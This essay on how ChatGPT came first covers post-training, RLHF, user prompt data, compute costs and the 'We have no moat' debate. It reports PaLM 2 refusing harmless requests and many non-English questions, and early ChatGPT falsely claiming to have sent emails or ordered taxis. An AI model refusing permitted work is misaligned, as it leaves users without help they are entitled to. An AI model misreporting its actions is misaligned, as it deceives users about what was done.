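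A good base model was not enough either, even for OpenAI. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast episode *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022. When OpenAI used its existing data and methods to turn it into an assistant, the results were occasionally amazing, but the model made things up a lot and sometimes wrote "pretty unhinged" answers. OpenAI released it in March 2023, about seven months after the base model was ready.

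### How much were real users' prompts worth?

OpenAI knew what people wanted from an assistant because customers were already using one. Labelers classed about 57% of the customers' prompts in InstructGPT's data as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% as classification or question answering. Public collections of language tasks concentrated on classification and question answering because a program can grade them easily. Ouyang and colleagues give this mismatch as one reason why GPT-3 did so much worse than InstructGPT when they trained it on those collections.

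Customers rarely gave the original GPT-3 instructions, because it didn't follow them well, so OpenAI had labelers write the first of these prompts, partly from the plans that people had described when applying for access. OpenAI trained an early model on those prompts, let customers try it on a test page and told them that the company might use what they typed for training. The researchers then capped the prompts at 200 per user. Other companies could have started the same way, but they would then have needed customers to supply more prompts.

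ChatGPT greatly enlarged this source. OpenAI made it free during what it called a research preview, asked users to report bad answers and offered up to $500 in credits in a feedback contest.

Lambert thought the prompts users send were the companies' main advantage. In Interconnects' *Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats*, he guessed that Google and OpenAI might each receive 100,000 prompts a day. Some open collections had barely 100,000 examples in total after obvious filtering. When he and his colleagues examined prompts from ShareGPT, they found about half of them useful for training, judging generously. A company can also see which users tend to write good prompts and what they do after reading an answer.

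Open collections grew soon afterwards. In July 2023, LMSYS (2023) released 33,000 Arena conversations, each with answers from two models and the user's vote. LMSYS-Chat-1M followed that September with a million conversations between visitors and 25 models. WildChat, published in 2024, contains about a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing them. By then Vicuna, Zephyr and Tülu 2 had done well with smaller public sets, so a lack of prompts alone can't have kept outsiders from reaching that level for long. But many of those public prompts came from ChatGPT users, so the open projects still depended on OpenAI having launched a popular product.

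Assistants also generalize beyond the prompts they are trained on. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, yet the model could follow instructions in French. Schulman said training a reward model on helpfulness would somewhat improve answers to technical questions even if the data contained none. He added that each skill takes much more effort with a weaker model. If he is right, a company with a weaker base model needs more prompts to get the same result.

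Building an assistant that people liked talking to did not require a large base of users. Anthropic's first assistant is the clearest example. Bai and colleagues had no customers, and their labelers invented the requests.

### What did the computing cost?

PPO had taken 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest InstructGPT model, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself, and supervised fine-tuning took only 4.9. To translate this into money, suppose that an A100, NVIDIA's standard training chip at the time, performs 125 trillion useful calculations per second and costs $1.50 an hour. GPT-3 would then need:

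$$\frac{3{,}640 \times 10^{15} \times 86{,}400}{1.25 \times 10^{14} \times 3{,}600} \approx 700{,}000 \text{ hours, or about } \$1 \text{ million}$$

The same calculation gives about 11,500 hours and $17,000 for PPO. The real cost would be higher, because generating answers uses chips less efficiently and because no team gets everything right in one run. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their data and all their training runs, including experiments, had cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

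Computing power therefore gave the leaders an advantage mainly in pretraining the base model. A well-funded university group could pay for the PPO stage but not for pretraining, where failed runs and engineers would add to the price above. Once Meta gave away LLaMA and then Llama 2, other groups could start from a base model without paying to pretrain one. Model size still mattered in the early rankings. The open models in the Arena in May 2023 had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, much smaller than most of their commercial rivals.

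### Why did ChatGPT come first?

A release date shows when a company chose to publish something, which may be long after it was able to. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said on a podcast that the company had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT. NDTV reports that Anthropic did not release it because it worried about setting off an arms race. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as calling the decision "very commercially expensive."

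The story is plausible, because Bai and colleagues described a working assistant in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. But it suits a company that presents itself as cautious, and nobody outside it can check how good that early Claude was. Google had also published papers on its chatbots Meena and LaMDA before ChatGPT, though Schulman thought these were better at playing a character than at practical work such as improving a user's code.

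ChatGPT was a smaller technical step than it looked to the public in November 2022, and some of OpenAI's apparent lead came from its willingness to release a free product. OpenAI did not treat ChatGPT as an obvious breakthrough. According to Schulman, his team worked on a conversational assistant for most of 2022 and let friends and family use it, but after GPT-4 finished training, people at the company "forgot about chat for a little while." Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had also released another instruction-following model, presumably text-davinci-003. Schulman said that putting a chat interface on that model would have come fairly close to ChatGPT, though its answers were less accurate and reflected its limits less well.

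### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic is the best case for the view that know-how travels with people. Two of its founders, Amodei and Tom Brown, had worked on the method since the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons. According to Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, the company's first announced funding, $124 million, came on May 28, 2021. Less than a year later, Anthropic published a detailed account of an assistant trained with RLHF on its own base models. This fits the pattern Collins observed with lasers.

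Anthropic's founders changed OpenAI's procedure. They skipped the stage in which a model learns from answers written by labelers and left out the extra pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into PPO. OpenAI had used reward models with 6 billion parameters because training larger ones could be unstable, while Anthropic trained them with up to 52 billion. Bai and colleagues concluded that the only essential steps were collecting human feedback, training a preference model on it and running reinforcement learning. Someone who knew the method only from the papers could hardly have known which steps were safe to drop. But the same facts could also mean that the method was robust, in which case a newcomer's mistakes should have mattered less.

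Money and talent explain the case about as well as experience with RLHF does. By the calculation above, $124 million would have paid for GPT-3's computing more than 100 times over. Brown was the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, and several other founders had worked on it, so they also knew how to train large base models. They were accomplished researchers who might have succeeded with a method they had never used. Separating these explanations would require a comparison with a team that had the same money and ability but no experience with RLHF.

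Google came closest to being that team in early 2023, though its researchers had their own experience with human ratings. It had more money than Anthropic and some of the field's best researchers and largest models. Yet in May 2023 PaLM 2 ranked sixth in the Arena, 153 points behind Claude and 12 behind Vicuna-13B. LMSYS found that it often refused harmless requests, such as pretending to be a computer terminal, and refused many questions in languages other than English. LMSYS roughly estimated that refusals accounted for about 21% of its defeats overall and 31% of those by the weaker chatbots.

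These look like failures of post-training rather than of the base model, which would suggest that experience mattered. But Google may have chosen to be cautious because it had a large business to protect. LMSYS also tested the version that Google sold to developers, which may have differed from the one in Bard. PaLM 2 still won 53% of its direct contests with Vicuna, so it ranked below Vicuna because of losses to other models.

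### "We have no moat"

In early April 2023, a document circulated inside Google arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting competitive advantage, contrary to what most investors believed. Dylan Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on May 4 as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Fortune (2023) named the document's author as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer.

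Sernau argued that open developers would overtake both Google and OpenAI, because they were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. A new technique called LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of changing the whole model, let anyone adapt LLaMA on a laptop in an evening. He also thought secrecy was pointless, because Google's researchers regularly left for other companies and took what they knew with them.

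His evidence for equal quality was weak. It was the scores GPT-4 gave Vicuna, the Koala user study, and OpenAssistant's claim that people chose its answers almost as often as ChatGPT's. Within weeks, the Berkeley researchers cast doubt on such tests. Six days after the leak, LMSYS reported a substantial gap between the commercial models and all the open ones. GPT-4 won 82% of its matches against Vicuna-13B, excluding ties.

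Patel and Ahmad said that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with the document. TechYes reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, believed it was genuine but rejected its conclusions. Lambert objected that the open models that had impressed Sernau had learned mostly from the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so their developers still needed the companies they were supposed to be overtaking. He also doubted that the companies' lead depended on a secret. He wrote that people had known the general design of GPT-4 since about the week of its announcement, yet nobody else had a model close to it.

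All of them had reasons to hold the views they did. Sernau wanted Google to release models of its own and work with open developers. Hassabis was defending his company's prospects. Lambert was building an RLHF team at Hugging Face and knew from daily work how hard it was to get data.

Sernau was right about GPT-3.5, which open models matched by the end of the year. But by then OpenAI had GPT-4 Turbo, which was rated 112 points above Tülu 2, a lead that corresponds to winning about two thirds of their head-to-head comparisons.

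### What Schulman thought outsiders could do

In May 2024, a year after the leak, Dwarkesh Patel asked Schulman whether better post-training protected a company from competitors. Schulman called it "something of a moat," because post-training was complex and required many skilled people and a lot of tacit and organizational knowledge. He added that the companies with the most serious pretraining also had the most serious post-training. That is largely why outsiders find it hard to tell which of the two gives a company its lead.

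Some of his examples show what such knowledge looks like. InstructGPT's task, to complete a text in a helpful way, had confused both the model and the labelers. When OpenAI changed the format to a conversation, the labelers had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave, and their work became more consistent. Early versions of ChatGPT also falsely claimed to have sent emails or ordered taxis. About 30 training examples largely fixed this, and the model learned to admit other limits the examples had not covered. The examples cost almost nothing to produce, but somebody had to notice the problem and know which examples would fix it.

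Schulman also agreed that GPT-4's rating had risen by about 100 points since its release, mostly through post-training. That is more than the gap between Vicuna-13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo in May 2023. OpenAI did not publish a comparison that would confirm Schulman's view. Later versions also did not always do better. In December 2023, LMSYS rated the June version of GPT-4 about 50 points below the March version, though it thought a change in the site's users might explain the drop.

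Earlier in the interview, Patel had asked whether anyone could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning OpenAI's models through its public service. "Not exactly," Schulman answered, but an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close. One round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because a model has trouble matching text it would not have produced itself. The outsider would have needed either several rounds in which people corrected the model's own answers or reinforcement learning. Schulman could not remember which models customers could fine-tune at the time. OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo for fine-tuning only in August 2023, so nobody could test his claim before ChatGPT appeared.

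He treated the base model and repeated feedback as more important than any hidden step in the algorithm. He ran post-training at OpenAI, so he had an obvious reason to call that work difficult. His remarks about copying deserve more weight because they went against his employer's interest. A company could train on another model's answers or use that model as a judge, he said, and "that catches you up to a large extent." He expected smaller companies to be doing this already and larger ones to avoid it because of the terms of service and their pride.

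OpenAI and Anthropic now accuse Chinese developers of much the same thing. Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic three months after the interview and moved to Thinking Machines in early 2025, taking his experience with him.
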